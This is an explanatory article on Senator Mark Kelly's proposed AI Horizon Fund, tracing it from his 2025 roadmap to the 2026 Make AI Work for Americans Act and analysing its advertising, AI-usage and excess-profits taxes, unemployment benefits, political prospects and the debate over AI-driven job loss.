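# Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund: taxing AI companies to support workers

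## From the 2025 roadmap to a Senate bill

The AI Horizon Fund is a proposed US federal trust fund that would collect money from large AI and technology companies and spend it mainly on workers whose jobs AI changes or eliminates. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, outlined the fund in a policy roadmap on 17 September 2025. On 24 September 2026 he introduced a bill to create it, the Make AI Work for Americans Act.

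Kelly designed the fund to make AI companies cover a share of the costs that AI imposes on other people. Workers lose jobs or have to retrain. Utilities build power plants and lines for data centers, the large computing sites that run AI, and may recover the expense from every household they serve. Without an arrangement like the fund, displaced workers, electricity customers and taxpayers bear these costs while the companies keep the revenue.

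The design combines a trust fund with mandatory spending. A trust fund is a federal account whose income the law reserves for stated purposes, as it does for Social Security. Mandatory spending is set by a standing law, so it does not need a new vote in Congress's yearly appropriations. A program with both features is hard to defund quietly because cutting it requires a new law.

### What the roadmap proposed

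Senator Mark Kelly's roadmap, *AI for America*, attributes American leadership in AI to a strong middle class, a good education system and bold investment in infrastructure. AI companies relied on all three to grow and still need them, he argues, so they should help maintain them. He adds that this is in the companies' own interest, because if AI strains the power grid and the labor market, they will run short of electricity and skilled staff and lose the public support their growth depends on.

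The appeal to self-interest supports a compulsory levy better than voluntary contributions. A company that pays to train electricians or strengthen the grid shares the benefit with competitors that paid nothing, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to pay. AI companies' reliance on public foundations doesn't by itself justify singling them out, because every large employer relies on schools, roads and power lines and pays ordinary taxes toward them. Kelly must also claim that AI companies put an unusual strain on those foundations, and he offers figures for both workers and infrastructure.

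Kelly's main figure for the effect on workers, 12 million "job transitions" by 2030, comes from *Generative AI and the Future of Work in America*, a July 2023 report by Kweilin Ellingrud and colleagues at the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. A transition is a move from one occupation to another as demand for labor grows in some fields and shrinks in others, so 12 million transitions could happen with no fall in total employment. The forecast also accounts for causes other than AI, such as an aging population, and it was published within a year of ChatGPT's release. It is a reasonable argument for spending on retraining, but a poor guide to how much disruption AI companies in particular will cause, which a tax on them would ideally track.

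The infrastructure figures are more closely tied to the industry. Data centers used about 4 percent of U.S. electricity when Kelly wrote, up from less than 2 percent in 2018, and he cites an estimate that the share could reach 12 percent by 2030. A data center can use 5 million gallons of water a day for cooling. Utilities have traditionally spread the cost of new infrastructure among all their customers, which Kelly considers unfair when data centers use as much power as entire towns.

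The fund therefore has two purposes, supporting workers and building infrastructure. For workers, it would pay for union apprenticeships, community college courses, credentials that employers in every state would recognize, and more generous unemployment insurance. Kelly contrasts his plan with Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade, which he says was underfunded and too often failed the people it served. For infrastructure, the fund would pay for clean power, a sturdier grid and access to water. Later in the roadmap, Kelly extends the fund to government agencies that would test AI models for misuse and to research on responsible deployment. He does not say how much each purpose would get.

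Kelly wants the fund's governance to be "insulated from short-term political or business pressures". He also wants industry to help guide the spending, alongside educators, unions and outside experts, but he does not explain how the fund would stay insulated from companies that advise it. The roadmap does not specify a board, a method of appointment or terms of office.

He offers three possible bases for the companies' payments:

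- large-scale use of public resources such as power, water and land;
- profits from digital advertising tools that use AI;
- windfalls in AI-based revenue.

A charge on power and water would make companies pay roughly in proportion to the strain they cause, and a data center operator would owe it even in a year of losses. Charges on advertising profits and windfalls would depend on ability to pay, and a company could owe a great deal even if it had displaced no workers. Kelly calls the list a starting point for conversation. He also suggests moving money out of federal programs that are no longer useful, and he asks, in one sentence, how the fund should reflect the workers' labor that went into AI.

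Kelly's plan set no tax rates, no minimum size for companies that would pay, and no revenue target for the fund, so an economist could not have estimated how much it would raise. He wanted to focus on the "biggest frontier companies", meaning the leading developers of advanced AI, but did not define them. He described the payments as "contributions" and revenues from industry, not as taxes.

### From partnership to obligation

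Kelly presented the roadmap on the day of its release, at an Axios summit in Washington. He described the fund as "a partnership between AI companies, the companies that benefit from AI, and the public", according to Senator Mark Kelly's *ICYMI*, his office's extracts from the conversation. He said the companies should contribute because it mattered to their own success. As Axios' *Mark Kelly* reported, he argued that AI companies need customers and that people without jobs do not buy much. He also spoke of avoiding a situation where 10 million people had lost their jobs to AI and had no good option, a much worse outcome than the 12 million changes of occupation in his roadmap.

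Kelly told the summit that he had consulted industry before publishing, that he hoped for Republican support, and that legislation would come "eventually". His hope for Republican support had some basis, since in 2022 he had played a key part in negotiating the CHIPS Act, a bipartisan law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing. Unlike that law, though, the fund would take money from an industry. Axios's reporters saw no clear path to enactment any time soon, in a story reprinted in Senator Mark Kelly's *In the News*. Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* pointed out that Democrats then controlled neither Congress nor the White House.

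A year later, Kelly took a harder tone when he previewed the bill on the Senate floor on 22 September 2026. Blog for Arizona's *In a Senate Floor Speech* (2026) quotes the speech at length. Kelly compared the state of AI to a shuttle launch in which the crew must listen when the alarms go off, and complained that "nobody is steering the ship". He criticized President Trump for calling Americans' fears about AI a hoax. He also criticized House Speaker Mike Johnson for saying that Congress was not qualified to write guardrails and for leaving on a seven-week recess.

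Kelly's case for the fund had also changed. *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported his argument that AI companies were getting rich from a technology "trained on the wealth of humanity's research, knowledge, and work", and that his bill would require them to give some of that wealth back. On this view, a company that built its product from other people's work owes them something, whether or not paying is good for business and whether or not the product has eliminated any jobs. This is a stronger reason to compel companies to pay than Kelly's 2025 appeal to partnership, since a partner contributes because it expects a return. But it also supports a broader use of the money than he proposed, because if AI draws on everyone's knowledge, then everyone has a claim on the proceeds. He would need a separate argument for putting workers first. The obvious one is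 need, which his speech also invoked by describing Arizonans who wake up wondering whether their job will disappear that day.

### The bill in Congress

Kelly introduced the bill two days after the speech. It would fund worker programs and higher unemployment benefits through taxes on digital advertising revenue, AI usage and excess profits, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The bill kept the advertising and windfall items from the roadmap's list in some form, but replaced the charge on power, water and land with a tax on AI usage.

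Kelly's bill had no co-sponsors on 25 September. Neither did a bill that Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, had introduced in June to give the public a stake in AI companies. Democrats had not agreed on a single plan for AI's economic effects, which may explain the lack of co-sponsors better than any objection to Kelly's design.

Other members of Congress, in either party, have said very little on the record about the fund itself. The supporters listed in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) include union presidents, former federal officials and Arizona mayors. Some Democrats favor taxing the industry in general, though that does not commit them to Kelly's version. CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* names Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon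 and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who wants a tax on tokens (the small units of text a model processes).

Wyden's view matters more than most because he is the top Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which handles tax legislation. Sanders's bill went to that committee on the day he introduced it, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825*, but the Republican chair decides what gets a hearing. The Constitution also requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House. The House would have to pass its own version first, or the Senate would have to attach Kelly's text to a tax bill the House had already sent over. On 13 October Targeted News Service announced that the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, had analyzed the bill, but the research staff routinely summarizes bills, so the analysis did not indicate that the bill was advancing.

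The timing was poor in any case. Kelly introduced the bill just before the Senate's last working week ahead of the midterm elections, when the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass concerned household electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Republican senators had blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and on 29 September the White House signed a voluntary safety accord with AI executives. Although those disputes were about safety, Congress was unlikely to pass a tax on AI companies if it would not pass rules for them.

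### Other bills on AI and work

Republicans have been more willing to join bills that collect information, including one of Kelly's. In 2026 he introduced the AI DATA Act with Jim Banks and Todd Young, both Republicans from Indiana. Kelly's *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI’s Impact* presents the bill as growing out of the roadmap. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the Census Bureau would add questions about AI to its business survey and publish the answers every quarter for ten years, and the Labor Department would survey employers monthly. The roadmap's proposal to measure what AI does to workers thus found Republican sponsors within a year or so, but its proposal to charge companies for the damage had not.

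In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Under a second Warner bill, the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), AI developers and users would disclose workforce data voluntarily. It also has one Republican co-sponsor, according to The Lobby News' *S. 4476*. Such data would help Kelly's fund, because sizing a program for displaced workers requires knowing how many there are. In the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte have included support for workers and small businesses in a broad package, the American Leadership in AI Act, which also covers technical standards, research and measures against AI-enabled crime, PYMNTS reported.

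Two other measures come closer to sharing AI's gains, though neither taxes AI companies. Wyden's October 2026 bill on unemployment insurance overlaps with the spending in Kelly's plan. Senator Mark Warner (2026) relies on competition in the framework he published in July. Its AI AGENT Act would open digital markets so that start-ups could offer AI agents, programs that shop, book travel or manage money for a user, on equal terms with the largest companies. If that worked, consumers would get some of the gains through better or cheaper services, but a call center worker who lost a job to these agents would not benefit directly.

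### After 3 January 2027

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Kelly would have to reintroduce the bill with a new number and list of co-sponsors. His term runs until January 2029, so he could do this in the next Congress.

The November 2026 midterm elections determined who controls the next Congress. The majority in each chamber chooses committee chairs and decides which bills reach a vote, so a Democratic majority in either one could give the fund hearings and an official revenue estimate. Passing it would be harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. The core of Kelly's fund is taxes and mandatory spending, which the Senate can pass by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. The bill might still lose parts that have little effect on the budget, such as the fund's governing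 council, under Senate rules.

The president can still veto a reconciliation bill. Trump promised in September that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the AI industry's growth, as Lau and colleagues report, and he holds office until January 2029. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans. So the fund's first realistic chance comes under the next president, unless Republicans change their minds about taxing the industry or Kelly gets part of the fund into a larger deal. Kelly is a possible presidential candidate in 2028, and the bill may serve as a campaign platform well before Congress votes on it.

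## How the bill would raise and spend the money

The bill would levy three taxes on the largest technology companies, covering digital advertising revenue, AI usage and excess profits. The money would go to training, higher unemployment benefits, paid service jobs and small businesses. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and pay it back over time.

Roll Call described the three taxes without giving their rates or the company size at which they would apply. Kelly probably specified both in the bill, since Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, praised its "admirably detailed revenue proposals" in an endorsement that Kelly published. Even without the rates, what is taxed shows a good deal about which companies would pay, and whether they would still pay in a bad year.

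### The digital advertising tax

A tax on advertising revenue takes a percentage of what advertisers pay a company, before the company subtracts its costs. At a hypothetical rate of 2 percent, a platform that sold $10 billion of ads would owe $200 million, whether it made $3 billion in profit or none. Governments like taxing sales because companies find them harder to move abroad than profits. A multinational can shift profit to a low-tax country by having a subsidiary there own its patents and charge for their use, but it can't move the people who see its ads.

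Maryland, the first American state to tax digital advertising, limits its tax to large companies. The rate rises with a company's worldwide revenue, from 2.5 percent above $100 million to 10 percent above $15 billion. A company in the top band with $100 million of advertising revenue in Maryland owes the state $10 million. Kelly's tax would need a similar cut-off to avoid also taxing newspaper websites and podcasters that depend on ads.

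The advertising tax has the loosest connection to AI. Google and Meta use AI to decide which ads people see, but both had huge advertising businesses long before ChatGPT, and a company that sells AI only by subscription would owe nothing. But the tax would provide dependable money from an established market, which would matter to a fund that must pay benefits from the beginning.

### The AI-usage tax

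Roll Call describes the usage tax as based on "generated data", which could mean tokens, but the bill apparently uses a different unit. It prices "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of binary data, according to a Bloomberg Tax commentary quoted by Leahey (2026), a tax lawyer who writes about technology. Leahey called this one of the bill's odd choices.

A kilobyte measures file size. Plain English text takes about one byte per character, so 10 kilobytes hold roughly 1,700 words, or about 2,500 tokens. Sound and pictures take far more space. An AI customer-service agent that types 750 words to a customer generates about 4.5 kilobytes, less than half of a 10-kilobyte taxable unit. Speaking the same words takes about five minutes and, at ordinary telephone quality, generates about 2,400 kilobytes of audio, or 240 units. The tax on the spoken version would be more than 500 times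 as high, though both versions do the same employee's work.

A company could lower its tax by compressing its files, unless the law specifies the format in which to measure them. File size is also a poor measure of how much computing went into an answer. An AI agent might work on an insurance claim for an hour and return a single word, "approve". If the tax applies only to the output the customer receives, the company would owe almost nothing for that hour, even though the agent did work that a claims adjuster used to do.

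One advantage of bytes over tokens is that a byte is the same size for every company. Each developer decides how its models split text into tokens, so a company facing a token tax could switch to longer tokens and report fewer of them. Representative Greg Casar's bill guards against this by taxing tokens or AI revenue, whichever tax is larger, as he explained in an interview carried by TaxProf Blog. A tax on AI revenue alone would avoid both problems, but it would miss AI that a company gives away or uses internally.

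The bill may also tax consumers' use of AI, since Roll Call mentions no exemption for them. If it has none, a student's homework questions would add to a company's tax in the same way as a bank's automated call center, even though only the call center puts anyone's job at risk. Tom Steyer, campaigning in California, proposed exempting consumers and charging a fraction of a cent for "large-scale corporate AI use," according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

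### The excess-profits tax

A government that taxes excess profits first has to decide what profit is normal. The United States taxed excess profits during both world wars and the Korean War. In the Second World War, a company could choose between two baselines, its average earnings in the late 1930s or a set return on the capital it had invested.

The two methods can produce very different tax bills. Take a company that earns $50 billion this year, has $300 billion invested and used to earn $20 billion a year. If the law treats a 10 percent return on capital as normal, $30 billion of the profit is normal and $20 billion is excess. If the law uses past earnings, $30 billion is excess. At a hypothetical tax rate of 25 percent, the company would owe $5 billion under the first method and $7.5 billion under the second. Using past earnings penalizes fast-growing companies and barely works for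 a young company that has never made a profit. Using invested capital favors companies that spend heavily on data centers, because every new building raises the profit they can earn free of the tax. Roll Call does not report which method Kelly chose.

Several of the best-known AI companies would owe nothing under either. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a catalogue from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. The profits are at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell the infrastructure for AI or the products that distribute it. The tax's early revenue would therefore depend on whether the bill defines these five as AI companies.

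It would also depend on which profit figure the law used. Companies often report much less profit to the tax authorities than to shareholders, because of deductions such as fast write-offs for new equipment. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon, compared with the ordinary corporate rate of 21 percent. If deductions explained the whole gap, Meta's taxable profit would be about a sixth of its reported profit. Under an excess-profits tax based on taxable income, very little of the profit at some of the world's most profitable companies might count as excess.

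For the next few years, the usage tax is the one that would reach developers like OpenAI and Anthropic, because it applies whether or not they make a profit. The advertising tax would fall mainly on Google and Meta. The excess-profits tax would come closest to Kelly's original idea of sharing a windfall, but it is the hardest of the three to predict.

### The $30 billion advance and the council

The $30 billion is an appropriation, meaning that Congress would authorize the Treasury to pay it out. This advance would let the fund pay for programs until the new taxes bring in money. That would take time because the Internal Revenue Service would have to write rules and forms, and companies would have to measure things they may never have measured before, such as kilobytes of AI output.

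Repayment over ten years without interest would then take $3 billion a year from the tax receipts, which the fund could not spend on workers. Roll Call gives no repayment schedule and doesn't say whether the fund would owe interest. If the taxes brought in less than Kelly expects, Congress would have to cut the programs, raise the taxes or leave the debt to the Treasury outstanding. If it left the debt outstanding, ordinary taxpayers would cover part of the cost.

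Kelly's office did not immediately respond when Roll Call asked how much the taxes would raise in a year. A tax on $100 billion of advertising revenue would raise roughly $1 billion for each percentage point. Revenue from the other two taxes is much harder to estimate, because one depends on how much output AI systems will generate and the other on profits that several developers have yet to make.

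Roll Call notes that the fund would depend on the companies making high profits. In a recession, advertisers cut their budgets and excess profits shrink or disappear, while more people claim unemployment benefits. The fund's income would fall just as its costs rose, unless it had built up a reserve in good years or could borrow from the Treasury again.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) calls the fund a "dedicated federal trust fund". Congress can set yearly limits on what a trust fund spends, as it does for highways, so the name alone does not make the spending mandatory. But according to press coverage reprinted in Kelly's *Kelly Releases AI for America*, he wanted the roadmap's fund to stay outside the normal appropriations process, and the bill looks like an attempt to do that. Its taxes go straight into the fund, and it promises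 the unemployed a minimum benefit, a promise that would be hard to keep if Congress had to approve the money each year.

A council of AI experts, including people from labor, higher education and workforce development, would oversee the fund. Roll Call does not say how large the council would be, who would appoint its members or what they could decide. Their influence would probably vary by program. They would have little to decide about unemployment benefits if the law set them at 75 percent of wages, but someone would have to choose which colleges, unions and employers get training grants. If the council made those choices, it would need rules on conflicts of interest, because its members would come from the same fields as the applicants.

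### Training, service jobs and small businesses

Under the bill, the money is meant to expand economic security, good jobs and community benefits while reducing the harms of AI adoption. Roll Call does not report how much each program would get.

Most public information about the training programs comes from the endorsements, which are better evidence of what the programs cover than of how they would work. Michael Crow, the president of Arizona State University, listed AI literacy, workforce training, postsecondary education and the needs of mid-career workers. A Teamsters local mentioned support for apprenticeships, which pay people while they learn a trade. The civil rights leader Al Sharpton spoke of paid work that comes with a credential. Whether training is paid may matter more to a 45-year-old with a mortgage than what it teaches, because few people can go six months without an income.

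The most unusual program would provide grants for what the bill calls "paid service-to-career pathways" into jobs that depend on human judgment, trust, physical presence, communication and personal relationships. Sperling described a major expansion of national service programs like AmeriCorps, in which participants work on public projects for a limited time in return for a modest allowance. For example, someone might assist in a classroom or a nursing home for a year and then move into a permanent job there.

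Sperling argued that this could help entry-level workers whom AI is squeezing out, because they would gain experience and judgment while serving. This is a good point, since unemployment insurance and retraining for people who have lost a job don't help a graduate who has never been hired. In an August 2026 Gallup survey that Roll Call cites, 27 percent of respondents feared that technology could soon make their job obsolete, and younger workers were especially likely to worry about this.

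The program rests on a guess about which jobs will keep needing people. AI systems already hold long spoken conversations, so jobs that depend on communication seem less protected than those that require physical presence. Jobs in child care and elder care are probably safer for longer, but they tend to pay badly. A service year could help a former bookkeeper get one of these jobs, but at a lower salary than before.

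The bill would also support entrepreneurship and small businesses. In an endorsement listed by Senator Kelly, Stephen Roe Lewis, governor of the Gila River Indian Community in Arizona, said the bill would provide opportunities for entrepreneurs, apprentices, and new and existing workers. This support fits the argument that AI lets one person do work that used to take a team, but it suits people with savings and a business idea better than it suits most people who have just lost a job.

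### Unemployment benefits

The most expensive promise would probably be a minimum unemployment benefit of 75 percent of a worker's earlier wage for 26 weeks. States now run unemployment insurance under federal rules, and each sets its own formula and maximum benefit. Many aim to replace about half of a worker's wage, but because of the maximums, people with middle or high wages often get much less.

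Kelly's own state of Arizona, for example, set its maximum benefit at $320 a week in 2022. Its formula sets the weekly benefit at 4 percent of wages in the best recent quarter. A worker who earned $1,000 a week would get $520 under that formula, but the maximum cuts it to $320. Kelly's bill would pay that worker at least $750 a week. The extra $430 a week would cost $11,180 over 26 weeks and raise the worker's total from $8,320 to $19,500. When Arizona's unemployment rate is below 5 percent, the state stops paying after 24 weeks, so the worker would get only $7,680 under state law and the difference would be $11,820.

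A million workers like this one, each claiming for the full 26 weeks, would cost about $11.2 billion extra. The $30 billion advance would cover about 2.7 million of them if the fund spent it on nothing else. The actual cost per worker would usually be lower, because many people find a job sooner and many states pay more than Arizona.

High earners could push the cost up again. If the bill has no upper limit on benefits, and Roll Call does not mention one, a software developer who earned $3,000 a week would get $2,250 a week, or $58,500 over 26 weeks. The fund could then spend more on one laid-off developer than on four call center workers. A limit would matter more here than in ordinary unemployment insurance because AI threatens many well-paid office jobs.

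Roll Call also reports no requirement that AI caused the job loss. Sharpton's endorsement refers to people who lose work "through no fault of their own", which is the usual test for unemployment insurance, so the higher benefit may well go to anyone who qualifies for the ordinary one. Workers would then avoid a difficult argument about why they were laid off. Trade Adjustment Assistance required an official finding that foreign trade had contributed to the layoffs. AI's role would be harder to isolate, because a company that buys AI software may also be losing customers or moving work abroad. But without such a requirement, AI companies would also pay for layoffs they had nothing to do with, such as those at a factory after a flood.

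People whom unemployment insurance normally excludes would miss out even if AI had plainly taken their work. A freelance translator whose clients have switched to AI is usually self-employed and cannot claim. Most people who resign before an expected layoff cannot claim either.

State unemployment systems could also cause difficulties. If the fund paid the difference between a state's benefit and 75 percent of wages, it would give $430 a week to the Arizona worker but only $250 to someone on the same wage in a state that already paid $500. A state could then save money by cutting its own benefits and letting the fund make up the difference, unless the law barred such cuts. Old computer systems are another obstacle. In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefit partly because many states could not quickly calculate a percentage of each worker's wages.

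### What changed from the roadmap

The bill is more definite than the 2025 roadmap, and its scope is narrower.

| | Roadmap (2025) | Bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, water and land | Possible charge on large-scale use | None of the three taxes |
| Advertising | Profits from AI-powered ad tools | Revenue from digital advertising |
| Windfalls | Windfalls in AI-based revenue | Excess profits of AI companies |
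| AI usage | Not among the suggestions | Tax on generated data |
| Starting money | No amount | $30 billion, repaid over time |
| Guidance or oversight | Industry, educators, unions and outside experts | Council of AI experts, including from labor, higher education and workforce development |
| Main spending | Workers, infrastructure and responsible use of AI | Workers and small businesses |

Kelly changed what would be taxed under the two revenue ideas he kept from the roadmap. The bill would tax advertising revenue instead of the profits from AI-powered ad tools. This avoids having to work out how much of Google's profit on an ad comes from AI, but it means the tax would cover digital advertising in general. For windfalls, the bill would tax profit instead of revenue. A developer whose sales jump while it still loses money might have owed something under the roadmap, but would owe no excess-profits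 tax under the bill.

Dropping the charge on power, water and land allows some companies to avoid paying. A firm that owns data centers and rents the space to AI developers uses a lot of electricity, but it may sell no ads and generate no AI output itself. Kelly could have kept such a charge, since Ramzanali's 34 options include a data center electricity tax and a water fee. A usage tax is a poor substitute because the electricity needed to produce 10 kilobytes of output can vary enormously with the model and the task.

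The bill also seems to drop the roadmap's infrastructure spending. Roll Call describes only work-related programs in the bill and attributes clean energy and grid resilience to Kelly's broader plan. The bill's language about community benefits and the harms of AI might be broad enough to allow some spending on power lines or water, but a household whose electricity bill rises because of a nearby data center would have no clear claim on the fund.

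## The case for and against the fund

Supporters argue that companies profiting from AI should pay for the disruption it causes, and that help should be ready before layoffs rise. Several critics also want better support for people who lose their jobs, but they object to a special tax on one industry. Some of them doubt that federal retraining works.

### The supporters' case

Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, said when he endorsed the bill that the companies bringing in AI "should pay to fix the societal harms it will cause". Gene Sperling wants "those profiting from AI-induced displacement of workers" to finance new careers, new businesses and service jobs. The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *American Leadership in AI, Science, and Innovation*, called contributions from major tech companies a "commonsense principle". Like Kelly's roadmap, it argued that the companies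 should contribute because they depend on workers and infrastructure.

The argument for taxing AI companies to support workers resembles the argument for making a factory pay for its smoke, but job loss, unlike smoke, is partly how a useful technology lowers costs. Nobody charged the makers of spreadsheet software for the bookkeepers it replaced. Also, the employer that cuts staff is usually a customer of an AI company, and it keeps the wages it saves.

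Supporters have a stronger argument in the size of the gains. Heather Boushey, an economist who advised President Biden, wrote in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Supporting Workers in an AI World* that AI-linked companies had gained $27 trillion in value in three years. If AI makes the country much richer, the people who gain can compensate those who lose and still be better off. But none of Kelly's three taxes applies to share prices, so the fund would collect part of this wealth only as it turned into sales or profits.

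One practical argument for acting early is that new benefit systems take years to build. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, recalled that when he was building internet platforms, policy came years after the consequences. The Center for American Progress (2024) had already warned Congress that if it waited, it would miss the chance to prevent hardship.

Union leaders Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers both praised the bill for giving workers a say. Erika McEntarfer, who used to run the Bureau of Labor Statistics, welcomed its help for new workers and people displaced mid-career, but did not mention the taxes.

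Kelly's office collected most of these statements, so they show who backs the bill but not how experts are divided on it. Polls suggest the general idea is popular. Ramzanali cites one in which 64 percent of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big tech companies, but an advocacy project published the poll, and the question was not about Kelly's fund.

### Objections and replies

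The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected to the roadmap, arguing that AI companies already pay taxes like any other business. It called the fund "targeted redistribution" that singles out earnings from one kind of innovation. Ramzanali's figures weaken that first claim, since they show that the leading AI developers have so far owed no federal corporate income tax and that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. But other companies that buy equipment can claim some of the same breaks. If big tech companies pay too little, Congress could narrow the breaks for everyone.

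Tax economists tend to prefer broad taxes on income from capital, such as profits and investment gains. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, argue for strengthening these taxes because most of AI's gains will probably go to capital. A broad tax would also raise money whichever companies succeeded. But it would not guarantee workers anything unless Congress reserved some of the revenue for them, as Kelly's trust fund would.

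Critics also warn that an AI tax would slow investment. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, predicts that investment would move abroad. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood compare taxing computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Both arguments concern taxes on the computing used to build or run AI, whereas Kelly would tax output. If his tax depended on the customer's location, a company could not escape it by building its data center abroad. A tax on output would still raise the price of AI for businesses that use it productively.

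The fund's effects depend heavily on the levy's rates. Reason warned about a levy that "grows too large and funds programs of dubious value". Companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI equipment and buildings in 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A fund that raised $10 billion a year would collect the equivalent of about 1 percent of that spending. This seems unlikely to stop the AI boom, though it would burden a developer that still depends on outside investors more than it would burden Google.

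Industry groups would rather keep contributions voluntary. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, told Roll Call (*AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*, 2025) that companies were already investing heavily in retraining. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution replied that a single firm finds it hard to justify spending on skills, which is why community colleges matter.

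Anthropic and OpenAI's foundation are helping to fund Raise Us, a voluntary $500 million program to prepare workers for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026). Raise Us's chief executive, former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, nevertheless endorsed Kelly's bill.

AI executives have been more open to taxes than their lobbyists have been. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model usage and called it a "reasonable solution to the problem" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay a 10 percent tax on its AI token usage. Supporting a tax in principle commits a company to little, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the taxes then before Congress.

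Two analysts at the Tax Foundation, which favors low rates and broad tax bases, object to the spending as well. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Bunn and Muresianu (2026) warn that a program for AI-displaced workers could fail as Trade Adjustment Assistance did. Few eligible people used that program, partly because each layoff had to be linked to trade. Bunn and Muresianu would improve ordinary unemployment insurance instead. This is a good argument against a separate AI benefit, but Kelly's bill apparently doesn't create one, since it would raise unemployment benefits regardless of why the job ended. On this part of the plan, the two sides disagree more about who should pay than about which system to use.

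### How large is the job loss?

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off about 1.6 million people a month in total. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts with other causes. Bunn and Muresianu note that many of the companies announcing AI layoffs were in financial trouble or had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022.

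The announcements have also become rarer. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs. Goldman separately estimated that, as of June, AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. That estimate is not limited to announced layoffs.

The wider labor market shows weak hiring and few layoffs. HRD America reported that unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026 and that payrolls fell by 6,000, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that new unemployment claims were averaging 195,000 a week, the lowest in the history of the series. Gallup's August survey measured workers' fears rather than their actual losses. AI may be keeping some young people from getting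 a first job, but that would not appear in layoff counts.

Goldman expects much more disruption later. Its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers, or about 15 million people, over a decade (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). He assumed that AI would eventually raise productivity by 15 percent. Briggs also found that companies have automated routine jobs mostly during recessions. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that the national unemployment rate rose.

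Others expect AI to change jobs more than it eliminates them. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that people will do more checking and supervision as AI takes over their core tasks. The evidence so far fits his view at least as well as Goldman's. But if Briggs is right about recessions, a calm labor market in a growing economy is weak evidence of what will happen in the next downturn. That possibility favors preparing early, and it makes the fund's loss of income in recessions a more serious weakness.

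The number of AI layoffs matters less to the fund's cost than the debate suggests. At 195,000 a week, new unemployment claims add up to about 10 million a year. If half of them led to 15 weeks of benefits, and the fund added $200 a week to each worker's benefits, it would spend about $15 billion a year even if AI had displaced no workers. Congress would be asking AI companies to finance a better safety net for all insured workers, which may be a good idea but needs a broader justification than the damage AI causes.

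### Who would bear the taxes?

A company that owes a tax can pass it on through higher prices, lower wages or lower payments to suppliers. Google has done this openly with digital advertising taxes abroad. After Britain introduced a 2 percent tax, Google added a 2 percent fee to advertisers' bills for ads shown there. It charged 5 percent in Austria, the same as the tax there, and initially 2 percent in France and Spain, where the tax is 3 percent.

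Google tries to pass the tax on by adding a surcharge to advertisers' bills, but advertisers may not bear the whole cost. Google sells many ads by auction. An advertiser who will pay at most $1 for a click, including the surcharge, can bid about 98 cents once Google adds 2 percent. If most advertisers lower their bids this way, Google collects the surcharge but earns less from the auction. If they keep bidding as before, they pay the tax, and some of it may reach shoppers through higher prices.

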